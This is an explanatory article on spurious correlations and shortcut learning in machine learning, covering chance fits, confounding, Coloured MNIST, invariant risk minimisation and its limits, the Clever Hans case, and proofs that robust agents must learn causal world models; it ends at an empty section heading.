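# Stable patterns and spurious correlations in learning systems: what theory, experiments and child development show about context and world models

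## What stable patterns, chance fits and spurious correlations are

A learning system, whether a computer program, an animal or a child, gets better at a task by picking up patterns in its experience. Some of these patterns hold only in the circumstances where the learner found them, and the learner often can't tell from its experience which ones those are. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and psychologists all work on this problem, using terms that overlap and sometimes conflict. The central term is *stable pattern*, a relation that still holds in new circumstances between a feature (anything the learner can measure, such as a colour or a sound) and an outcome.

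*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the stock example, a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to sort photographs of cows from photographs of camels. A neural network is a program that adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. This one trains on photographs that show most cows in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It scores well, but then fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach because it has learned to answer "cow" for green landscapes and "camel" for beige ones.

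The training worked as designed. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation*, pools all the examples and searches for the program f with the smallest average error, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label and ℓ a penalty for a wrong answer. The formula has no term for where a picture came from or which part of it a person would look at. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) calls background colour "a very easy signal to use", and relying on it adds little to the average error because cows on sand are rare.

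Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, where 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. Each country is an *environment*, a set of circumstances in which someone gathers data, and each environment has its own statistics. A hospital or a season can be an environment too. Suppose camels stand on sand in the same proportions, and the two collections are the same size, with as many camels as cows. The grass rule is then right about 80% of the photographs from the first country, 90% from the second and 85% overall. But it gets every cow on the beach wrong, because of a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of data met later.

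The rule scores 85% overall but gets every training picture of a cow on sand wrong. Researchers measure such failures with *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup of examples where a model does worst. Pooling the data also hid that the link between grass and cows rose from 80% in one country to 90% in the other, while the look of a cow stayed the same. Some training methods try to exploit that contrast.

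### Luck and lasting bias

A *chance fit* is a match between a feature and an outcome that arises by luck in a finite sample. Suppose someone tosses 1,000 numbered coins for every photograph and records the results as extra features. With ten photographs, each coin has a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) chance of matching all ten labels, with heads for cow and tails for camel. On average, about one of the thousand coins will therefore match every label (1000/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.98). With twenty photographs, the expected number of perfect matches drops to about 0.001 (1000/2²⁰), and each further photograph halves it. Adding features raises it. With a million coins and twenty photographs, the expected number is again about one, and even a small photograph has a million pixels.

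Real data often have this lopsided shape. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) give the example of genetics, where a single microarray holds tens of thousands of measurements. They warn that data with so many variables produce correlations between an outcome and unrelated variables, which they call "spurious". It seems better to call these chance fits, since more data removes them, and to keep "spurious" for correlations like the grass rule, which remain however much data is added.

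From 100 pictures of the second country's cows, an analyst would estimate the share on grass at 90%, give or take 3 percentage points. From 10,000, the estimate would be 90%, give or take 0.3. More pictures make the estimate more precise but don't weaken the link between cows and grass. The usual check, testing the program on photographs kept back from training, exposes the lucky coin, whose score falls to about 50%, but not the grass rule, which scores 85% again.

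The same goes for a *confounder*, a third factor that influences two variables and so makes them correlate. Imagine a drug that does nothing, for an illness that kills 20% of men and 50% of women regardless of treatment. Of 100 men and 100 women with the illness, 90 men and 30 women take the drug. Among the 120 takers, 33 die, or 27.5%. Among the 80 others, 37 die, or about 46%. The useless drug appears to save lives, and it would look just as effective with 200 million patients in the same proportions. *Chapter 10*, a set of course notes on the epidemiology textbook of Hernán and Robins, makes the same distinction between chance and bias. According to the notes, the first part of the textbook imagines study populations so large that random variability disappears, while bias from confounding, selection and measurement remains.

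An *intervention* reveals that the drug has no effect on deaths. Intervening means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. If a doctor hands out the drug by coin toss, takers and non-takers have the same mix of men and women, and 35% of each group die.

Statisticians have long known about the effect in the drug example. Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, observed that a mixture of different groups can show a correlation even when no group shows one on its own, and wrote that such a correlation "may properly be called spurious". Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, reproduces the passage in his lecture slide *PEARSON'S SHOCK*. Pearson had first used the term "spurious correlation" for something narrower. In Udny Yule's version, from his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, someone measures three bones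 of the human skeleton, groups the measurements in threes at random, and divides two of each three by the third. The two ratios correlate at about 0.5 only because they share a divisor.

### Stable is one thing, causal another

Statistics has since come to call a correlation spurious whenever neither variable causes the other. This definition is a poor guide to which patterns a learner can trust. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of moonlight and tides. The moon's phase governs both the brightness of the night and the tidal range, the difference between high and low water. Neither affects the other, but someone who knew only how bright the nights were could predict the tidal range fairly well. The relation is not linear, because the brightest and the darkest nights both go with the largest tides. The correlation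 is spurious by the statistical definition, but as a basis for prediction it has held for as long as there have been people to observe it.

Predicting the tide from moonlight would fail if someone intervened, for example by lighting the beach with floodlights, because the sea would not respond to them. Arjovsky and colleagues include among their possible environments one in which someone switches off the Sun. The prediction would fail there too, because the Moon would go dark while the tides continued. "Stable" therefore always means "stable across a particular set of environments", and the wider that set, the fewer non-causal relations hold throughout it. Moonlight is enough for a forecaster who only observes, but an engineer who wants to change the tide needs to know its cause.

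Causal relations can be unstable too. Bell and Wang mention that as Montréal warms up, more people take their morning coffee outdoors. Warmth plausibly brings them out, but only until every table is taken, and in a desert city in July more warmth would drive them back in. The relation is real, but it depends on the place. *Context* is the part of a learner's present circumstances that it can observe, such as the place, the season, earlier inputs or an instruction. Across the world, temperature predicts café crowds much better when combined with the city and the month than it does alone. Knowing the context can therefore make an unstable pattern usable, provided that the learner has seen enough contexts to work out how the relation varies.

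| Pattern | Does one cause the other? | Does more data of the same kind remove it? | Does it hold in new circumstances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin in 1,000 and ten animal labels | No | Yes | No |
| Green background and cows | No | No | No, it fails on a beach |
| Moonlight and tidal range | No | No | Yes, unless someone intervenes on the light |
| Moon's phase and tidal range | Yes | No | Yes |
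| Warmth and coffee outdoors | Yes | No | Only in some places and seasons |

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang searched an academic database for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut", with at least one citation and a freely available text, and found 713. They drew 200 at random, discarded the irrelevant and the poor ones, and kept 49. Another 16 from the bibliographies made a first round of 65, which both of them read and coded to build a set of categories. They then applied the categories to the 513 papers left over, which yielded 222 more, for a final sample of 287. Only 12 of these, or 4%, defined spuriousness causally. The rest, where they gave a reason at all, gave one or more of four:

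- *Generalisability* (126 papers, 44%): a model should use correlations that hold on unseen data.
- *Relevance* (104 papers, 36%): a model should use what belongs to the task, such as the animal and not its background.
- *Harmfulness* (80 papers, 28%): a model should avoid correlations that hurt people, such as the link between sex and hiring that Amazon's screening tool picked up from past résumés.
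- *Human-likeness* (53 papers, 18%): a model should use the cues a person would use, for instance an object's shape before its texture.

The counts depend on how the coders read the papers and on the three search phrases used. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list other names for the problem, including "dataset bias", "group robustness" and "simplicity bias", and searching for those might have changed the proportions. These limits less easily explain why so few papers define the term causally.

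The four grounds often agree. A chest X-ray classifier that reads a hospital's metal marker instead of the lungs fails on all of them. But the grounds can also conflict. Most nurses in the world are women, so a program that draws every nurse as a woman follows a correlation that generalises quite well, yet people still object to it. Bell and Wang find a gap in each ground. Relevance depends on the available labels. A standard photograph of a tench shows a man holding up his catch, and he is irrelevant only because the label set has no label for anglers. People in different societies see differently, so "human-like" has no fixed meaning, and medical systems are meant to outperform doctors. No correlation generalises across every conceivable change, and researchers seldom specify which changes they have in mind.

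Formal definitions identify associations, but a person still has to judge which ones are spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, but in the training pictures grass predicts cows very well. It stops doing so only in other settings, which the definition doesn't specify. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts an attribute a and a label y as spuriously correlated when P(y | a) differs from P(y) in the training data. A camel's hump meets this condition just as the sand does.

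From here on, *spurious correlation* means a relation that really holds in the training circumstances but fails in others. This is the generalisability ground with chance fits excluded. Anyone can check for a spurious correlation by gathering data in other circumstances, but they have to specify which ones. For example, grass is a good sign of a cow for a farmer who will only ever photograph animals in one green valley.

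A spurious correlation in the data is harmless if the model ignores it. *UNMASK* separates the correlations in the training data from the subset that a trained model exploits, called *shortcuts*. Counting how many cows in the images stand on grass can reveal a possible shortcut, but showing that a network uses it requires changing the grass and checking whether the network's answer changes.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed a famous shortcut in essentially this way. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught Hans arithmetic. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that the horse gave 90 to 100% correct answers when the questioner knew the solution and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the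 questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. (In another 11, nobody could be sure what he had seen.) Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made, without noticing, when the taps reached the right number. The jerk accompanied the right answer at every exhibition where the questioner knew the sum and stood in view. Pfungst also tested Hans in conditions where he could not see a jerk at the right number, either because the questioner did not know the answer or because the questioner was out of sight.

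Researchers now call a model that relies on such cues a "Clever Hans predictor". In one popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and networks trained to recognise blond hair tend to use the person's sex as well. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes the problem as widespread even in foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of data.

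### Two senses of "world model"

A learner can arrive at right answers by picking up cues, or by working them out from an internal model of its surroundings. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that the term "world model" is used for video predictors, learned simulators and programs that generate observations and actions together, and notes that even a simple rule for choosing actions can count as containing a world model implicitly.

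In Zhu's notation, the surroundings at time t are in some state s_t, which the agent (any system that acts) usually cannot see in full. The agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t, and the surroundings move to a new state s_{t+1}. For example, when a herder hears a cowbell behind a barn, the cow's position is part of the state, the sound is the observation, and opening the gate would be an action.

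In the first sense, a world model is a representation of the present state. The agent forms an estimate p(s_t | h_t) from the history h_t of everything observed and done so far, for example that the cow is probably behind the barn. In the second sense, a world model predicts what follows an action, p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), such as that the cow will wander into the road if the gate opens. The classical method of tracking a hidden state uses both kinds of model. It applies the predictor to the last estimate, then corrects the result against the new observation.

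Having one does not guarantee having the other. A network might encode where every piece stands on a chessboard but contain nothing that could compute the position after a given move. From here on, *state representation* means the first sense, and *world model* alone means the second.

Even for the second sense, it matters where the predictions come from. A network can learn what usually comes next from video alone, with no record of anyone's actions. In such footage, umbrellas tend to open shortly before heavy rain. A network that learned this pattern perfectly could still wrongly predict rain when somebody opens an umbrella on a clear day.

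## Theory: what data can reveal, and why training favours shortcuts

The mistake about umbrellas and rain comes from the data, because a record of how often things occur together usually fits several accounts of what causes what. For small artificial problems, mathematicians can prove exactly how much such a record can reveal about causes. They can also prove how training behaves on these problems, which helps explain why networks often rely on an easy cue when a better one is available.

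### Three explanations for one dataset

Arjovsky and colleagues built a much-studied problem of this kind, *Coloured MNIST*, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured the images by final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swapped the colour in 20% of the images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test. The digit's shape therefore matches the final label in 75% of images in both training and test. The colour matches it in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% in the test.

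Suppose someone pools equal numbers of images from the two training environments and throws away the record of which came from where. Out of 10,000 images, the expected counts are:

| What matches the label | Pooled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 6,375 | 750 |
| Colour only | 2,125 | 250 |
| Shape only | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Neither | 375 | 2,250 |

In the process that made these images, shape influences the label and the label influences colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces the problem to two yes-or-no inputs and has the label come first, influencing both shape and colour. A third process could choose red or green by coin toss, make the label match the colour 85% of the time, then draw a digit whose shape matches the label 75% of the time. If half the labels are 1, all three processes produce each combination of shape, label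 and colour in the same proportions, so no method of analysis could tell them apart from pooled images, however many there were. But if somebody chose the colours by hand, the labels would depend on those choices only in the third process.

Statisticians call the causal structure *not identifiable* from such data. The problem is at least as bad with continuous measurements. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, point out that if all environments are identical and the variables follow a joint bell-curve distribution, every subset of the candidate variables fits as a possible set of causes.

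Researchers often create this situation by shuffling their data. The digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this mixing destroys the information that shows whether a pattern is stable.

### Why the best pooled rule follows colour

The table also shows that ordinary training on the pooled images should lead a model to rely on colour. Shape and colour point to different labels on 3,250 of the images, and colour is right on 2,125 of those, or about 65%. Always following colour therefore produces fewer errors than any other rule based on the two features. It gives 85% accuracy in training, against 75% for following shape, but only 10% in the test.

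Shape still affects the prediction, but only its confidence. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* calculates the best predictor for the pooled data, with labels of −1 and +1 and a penalty of half the squared error. This predictor outputs 0.89 when both features point to +1, and 0.31 when colour points to +1 and shape to −1. The output always has the sign that colour points to. In the test, the predictor's average penalty is 0.985, almost twice the 0.5 of a program that always outputs zero.

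Trained networks come close to these figures. With ordinary training, Arjovsky and colleagues' networks averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data over ten runs. The training score is slightly above the theoretical 85%, presumably because the networks also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Networks trained on grey versions of the same images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test, near the 75% ceiling for shape alone.

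As with the cows and the grass, pooling the two environments hid that colour was more reliable in one than in the other, while shape was equally reliable in both.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

*Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, uses exactly this kind of fact. For each subset S of the measured variables, it tests whether the target depends on that subset in the same way in every environment. Formally, the condition is

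Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ),

where Yᵉ is the target in environment e, X_Sᵉ are the variables in the subset, g is one function for all environments, and εᵉ is random noise. The noise must be independent of X_Sᵉ and have the same distribution everywhere. The method then keeps only the variables that appear in *every* subset that passes. The reasoning is that the full set of direct causes must pass, provided that no environment intervenes on the target itself and no hidden confounder affects it. So whatever all the passing subsets share must be among the causes, apart from a controlled risk of statistical error.

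One of their examples comes from experiments that knocked out genes. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in the observational data, so the empty subset, which uses no predictors, failed. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for a second gene's activity, so the second gene passed as a candidate cause.

On Coloured MNIST, given shape and colour as two ready-made variables, the method would identify no causes. Shape alone passes, while colour alone and the pair both fail. But the empty subset also passes, because half the labels are 1 in both environments, so no variable belongs to every passing subset. This result is reasonable, because the data fit a process in which the label influences shape and not the reverse. If the second environment had contained more high digits, and labels had still followed shape 75% of the time, the empty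 subset would have failed and the method would have identified shape as a cause.

Photographs don't come with ready-made variables, and testing every subset of pixels is hopeless. *Invariant risk minimisation*, the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, has a network construct its own features. Its objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every training environment e.

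Φ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, and w is the classifier that turns those features into an answer. ∘ means applying Φ first and then the classifier. Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and w̄ stands for any alternative classifier. Without the constraint, this would be ordinary training. The constraint allows only features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. Uninformative features would also satisfy it, but they predict badly, so minimising the sum of errors rules them out.

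Checking the constraint means solving a separate training problem for each environment, so in practice the method uses a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Now Φ produces the answer directly, w is a single number that multiplies it, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The slope shows whether making all the answers a little more or less confident would reduce the error in that environment.

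For example, a rule that follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment, where colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second. With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is how strongly the answer favours the right label, the slopes are about +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares sum to 0.015. A rule that follows shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both environments, but its summed error is about 0.28 higher. The shape rule therefore beats the colour rule only when λ exceeds roughly 19.

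With this penalty, Arjovsky and colleagues' networks scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. The penalty lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised test accuracy by about 50, even though the researchers had not specified that colour was the problem.

The link with causation is clearest in another of their examples. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂, with random noise added at each step. The noise in X₁ and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, while the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, because a precise measurement of an effect is a better guide than a noisy cause. Using X₁ alone with a weight of 1 predicts less well but is the only informative rule that stays the same. It also survives an intervention that sets X₂ to a million,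 which would make the other predictions absurd. (Invariant causal prediction fails here, since it requires equal noise in Y across environments.)

### When invariance misleads

Two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST because colour was the only unstable feature. Suppose instead that cows tend to appear with both grass and blue sky. The link with grass has a strength of 1 in the first country and 3 in the second, while the link with sky has a strength of 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither link is stable, but the sum of greenness and blueness has a strength of 4 in both countries, so it looks stable if the noise is also the same. In a third country where both links have a strength of −1, the sum has a strength of −2, and a high value goes with the absence of cows.

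Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this happens in general. Their model has a set of stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d unstable ones, whose average values for each label differ between environments. The observations are a linear mixture of all these features, and the number of examples is unlimited. Under mild conditions, the optimum of invariant risk minimisation uses only the stable features if there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, a predictor that uses some combination of unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so the method prefers it. Photographs with a thousand unstable features would therefore need at least 1,001 environments.

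For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that agrees with the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data, and with an ordinarily trained one almost everywhere else. It incurs very little penalty because the training examples on which it differs from the invariant predictor are exponentially rare. In a sufficiently distant environment where the unstable correlations reverse, its error rate is around 97.5% or higher. This proves that the penalty doesn't exclude such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

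The number of environments needed depends on the method. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, prove that for a different algorithm it grows only with the logarithm of d. The algorithm divides the environments into small groups and examines one group per round, keeping only combinations of features whose statistics match across that group. A misleading combination that matches by chance in one group will rarely match in the next. The proof assumes that the relations among the unstable features vary randomly between environments, and the result relies heavily on this assumption. Chen and colleagues mention that, under the same assumption, an even simpler algorithm needs only a constant number of environments, but they call that algorithm extremely brittle.

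More environments don't always fix the practical penalty either. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* changes the numbers so that shape is right 90% of the time in every environment, while colour is right 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. The ideal invariant predictor has a test loss of 0.18, and ordinary training has 0.28. The solution that makes every slope zero has 0.38, so it depends on colour more than ordinary training does. All three give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. The slopes can be zero despite this dependence on colour because they only measure the effect of scaling all predictions together. Too much confidence where shape and colour agree can therefore cancel too little where they disagree.

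The stable feature itself may also be distributed differently in different environments. Chen and colleagues assume that it is not, as do many methods that look for features with the same distribution, within each class, in every environment. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives a counterexample, which a medical test can illustrate. In this illustration, a patient is ill if the true value of some substance is zero or more. Each hospital's instrument adds a fixed offset to that value, and the program sees both the reading and the offset.

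- In the first hospital the offset is 1. True values lie evenly between 1 and 3 for ill patients and between −2 and 0 for healthy ones, which gives readings of 2 to 4 and −1 to 1.
- In the second the offset is 2, and true values lie between 0 and 2 for the ill and between −3 and −1 for the healthy. The readings are again 2 to 4 and −1 to 1.
- In the third, which the program meets only in the test, the offset is 0, and true values lie between 0 and 2 for the ill and between −2 and 0 for the healthy.

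The raw reading has the same distribution within each class in both training hospitals, so it passes the invariance test. A cut-off of 1.5 classifies every training patient correctly. In the third hospital, this cut-off detects only the quarter of ill patients whose readings exceed it, and overall accuracy drops to 62.5%. Subtracting the offset from the reading would give the right classification in every hospital, but the corrected value fails the test because the two training hospitals had different mixes of patients.

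Invariant risk minimisation could not distinguish between the raw reading and the corrected value either. A reading between 2 and 4 means illness in both training hospitals, so rules based on either one satisfy the method's constraint and make no errors. Mahajan and colleagues prove a more general limit. In their model of how images arise, even data that include interventions on the environment can fit several candidates for the causal features. Choosing among them requires an assumption, for instance about which images show the same object.

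### Why the easy feature comes first

Coloured MNIST has random errors in its labels, so colour is a better predictor in training than the digit's shape. In the cows and camels example, however, the animal's shape always determines the label, while the grass rule is right about 85% of the time, so a program that completely minimised its average error would use the shape. Networks learn the background anyway, which must have something to do with how they approach the minimum. They use *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network) in the direction that most reduces the current error.

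Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) made a numerical version of the cow problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. Five numbers describe the animal and five describe the background. The background matches the animal 95 to 99% of the time. The animal's own numbers always identify it, but they are a hundred times smaller, so a program needs large weights to use them, and gradient descent has difficulty reaching those. When tested on shuffled backgrounds, programs trained the ordinary way were wrong 40 to 47% of the time, and those trained with three invariance methods were wrong 42 to 50% of the time. A program that relied only on the background would do about as badly. Programs trained on shuffled backgrounds made no errors, so the perfect rule could be learned.

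Features can also be hard to learn because of their form. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of networks to learn a simple feature before a complicated one, or instead of it. Harshay Shah and colleagues introduced the "slab" data in 2020 to detect it. One feature separates the two classes with a single cut, while the other alternates between the classes in bands and needs several cuts. Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on a version in which the simple feature was clean in one environment, slightly noisy in a second and pure noise in the test. With ordinary training, the networks scored 100% and 96% in the two training environments and 57.6% in the test. When they added a penalty that pushed the network's responses to examples with the same band value closer together, the test score rose to 77.8%. So the networks could use the bands, but ordinary training mostly failed to teach them to.

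*Gradient starvation* is an older name for one reason a network may never learn the harder feature. With the logistic loss, each training example's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the margin m is zero when the network is undecided and negative when it is wrong. This factor is 0.5 for an undecided example. Once the grass rule has given cows on grass a margin of 5, the factor for each of them is only 0.007. These examples then contribute almost nothing to further learning, including learning to detect cow shapes, even though every one of them shows a cow.

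The cows on sand, with a margin of −5, still have a pull of 0.993 each. Their effect on training depends on how common they are. If they make up 15% of the photographs, they supply nearly all the remaining pull, and training can move on to the animal's shape. But if they are only one in ten thousand, their pull averages about 0.0001 per photograph, too little for training to learn much about shape.

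### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that something like this happens in a small neural network. Each example is a list of d numbers, all either −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or, or *XOR*. Neither number alone helps predict the label, just as you can't tell whether a staircase lamp with a switch at each end is lit by looking at one switch. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples (a different λ from the penalty weight above). The remaining d − 3 numbers are random, with −1 and +1 equally likely. The labels contain no errors, so the XOR rule is always right.

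The network has two layers and p neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σⱼ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x),

where x is the example, wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. The sign of f is the network's answer. Training adjusts both layers together with the logistic loss and uses a batch of fresh examples at every step. The theorem requires small random starting weights, a small step size, batches much larger than d, and very few exceptions: λ must be far below 1/log d. For a million inputs 1/log d is about 0.07.

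Training then goes through three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight. From then on the two reinforce each other.
2. In the second stage the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights also grow in proportion to their size, but they start with a disadvantage of roughly a factor of √d. The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so it gets a pull from the first step. A neuron gets a pull towards XOR only to the extent that it already combines the first two inputs in the right way, which random starting weights barely do. By the end of this stage the network's answer is the shortcut on nearly every example.
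3. The third stage takes up most of the training. The shortcut's growth slows as the margins on ordinary examples become large, and those same large margins suppress the growth of the XOR weights exponentially.

By the end of training, with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it does not. Worst-group accuracy is therefore close to zero. Overall accuracy is about 1 − λ, so the network would score very well on more data of the same kind. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that the same kind of network learns XOR when no shortcut is present, and LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a shortcut, when present, still dominates after about the same amount of training. So the failure doesn't come from noisy labels, a shortage of examples or a network too weak for the task.

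The theorem does not rule out that the network would learn XOR with more training, and its condition on λ is severe. In simulations with 100 inputs, the XOR weights stayed suppressed when 10% of the examples were exceptions. With a larger share, several neurons learned XOR after around 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a single idealised neuron that has already learned the shortcut, and find that its XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%, so the weight grows almost thirty times more slowly at 0.1% than at 10%. Discarding some of the ordinary examples raises λ, so it may help a network even though it leaves less data.

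The proof assumes a much simpler setting than real training. Real networks have many layers, usually train on the same examples repeatedly, and often start from weights shaped by earlier training on other data. A photograph contains many useful features and many possible shortcuts that compete during training. The proof also depends on inputs that are exactly −1 or +1. It shows that gradient descent alone can produce a lasting preference for a shortcut, but not how often this happens in practice.

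Batch size may matter more than it seems to. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, model training examples as players that reinforce either the shortcut or the correct feature. They conclude that training on all the data at once favours shortcuts, whereas training on small random batches favours the correct feature. In their experiments on a version of Coloured MNIST, networks learned colour first and came to rely mainly on the digit later, and smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour. These results may not contradict the XOR theorem, which also uses random batches, because the theorem's batches are so large that they barely differ from one another, making its training similar to training on all the data at once. Li and colleagues also assume from the start that the network contains separate parts for the shortcut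 and the correct feature, whereas in the XOR simulations such parts formed only when exceptions were fairly common.

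## Theory: proofs that general agents must model their world

Coloured MNIST and the XOR problem show how a network can do well in training without learning any pattern that holds elsewhere. Two theorems instead assume that an agent already copes with many different circumstances or goals, and derive what it must have learned. Both proofs use only the agent's choices, not its internal workings. The agent faces a series of slightly different problems, and the point at which its choice changes is used to calculate a probability that it never stated.

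### Agents that cope with changed environments

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A *causal model* specifies which variables directly influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it predicts what will happen after an intervention as well as what an observer will see. The theorem applies to agents whose *regret*, the gap between their average payoff and the best achievable, stays low under every intervention in the set without retraining.

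An intervention can fix a variable at some value, shift it or flip it. A mixture applies one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force. This makes its task easier, so an agent that must detect the change by itself needs at least the same knowledge. The assumption also shows a limit of context, because even an agent that knows exactly what has changed needs causal knowledge to work out the consequences.

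Richens and Everitt illustrate the set-up with a doctor who treats diseases that nobody can observe directly. The doctor must decide whether to give a painkiller to everyone in a ward. Giving it is worth 3 points for a patient with inflammation and −1 point for a patient without it, because of side effects. Withholding it is worth 0. Infection causes inflammation, which affects 70% of infected patients and 10% of the others. An outsider knows the payoffs but not these percentages, and sees only the doctor's decisions.

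The outsider can find the 10% in a thought experiment with three steps:

1. Clear the infection in every patient. The painkiller is now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 on average, so a perfect doctor withholds it.
2. Induce inflammation in every patient instead. The painkiller is worth 3, so the doctor gives it.
3. Clear the infection in a random share q of the patients and induce inflammation in the rest. The average worth is −0.6q + 3(1 − q), which falls to zero at q ≈ 0.833. At that point the doctor switches from giving the painkiller to withholding it.

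The outsider doesn't know p, the rate of inflammation among patients cleared of infection, but does know that the average worth is zero at the switch, so q(4p − 1) + 3(1 − q) = 0. Substituting q = 0.833 gives p = 0.1.

If every patient has the infection, the doctor gives the painkiller, so the outsider mixes in patients without inflammation. The switch then comes at q ≈ 0.357, which gives an inflammation rate of 0.7. The two rates differ, so infection must influence inflammation. A third series of mixtures, which leaves the infection unchanged, shows how common it is. The outsider can therefore recover the whole model by observing when a single yes-or-no decision switches, including relations between variables that the doctor never sees. The general proof works through larger models one variable at a time and covers every variable that influences the payoff directly or indirectly.

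If the doctor is imperfect, the outsider's estimate is less precise. If the regret can be as high as 0.1 points, the doctor may switch anywhere between q = 0.806 and q = 0.861, so the outsider's estimate of the 10% could be anything from 7% to 13%. For small regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret. If infection raised the rate of inflammation only from 10% to 12%, the outsider could not be sure that it had any effect. Richens and Everitt's method leaves such doubtful links out, so it can miss weak causes but doesn't add false ones.

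They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the payoff difference between the two decisions, the procedure identified the correct causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing the direction.

Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret decisions after any such change, and for any other payoff that depends on the same variables.

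Some of the theorem's conditions are mild. The best decision has to depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could always make the same decision without knowing anything about its environment. The theorem also has rare exceptions, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average, and so never affects the best decision. Another condition is that the decision must not influence the variables that determine the payoff. Labelling a photograph meets this condition but steering a robot does not, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

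The proof has a demanding condition, which is that the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including the hidden ones. A doctor, for example, would have to show good judgement even in wards where someone induced inflammation at random, which no real doctor has done. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent coping with fewer interventions would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

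The theorem also implies that limits on data limit what agents can learn. The pooled images of Coloured MNIST fit three different causal processes, but a program that made the best possible guesses after every intervention on shape, colour and label would reveal which process generated them. No training method can therefore produce such a program from the pooled images alone, unless it adds assumptions that happen to be right. Unlabelled images from the new environment could help. If labels influence colours, for example, a change in the mix of labels will usually change the mix of colours too.

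### Agents that reach goals with many steps

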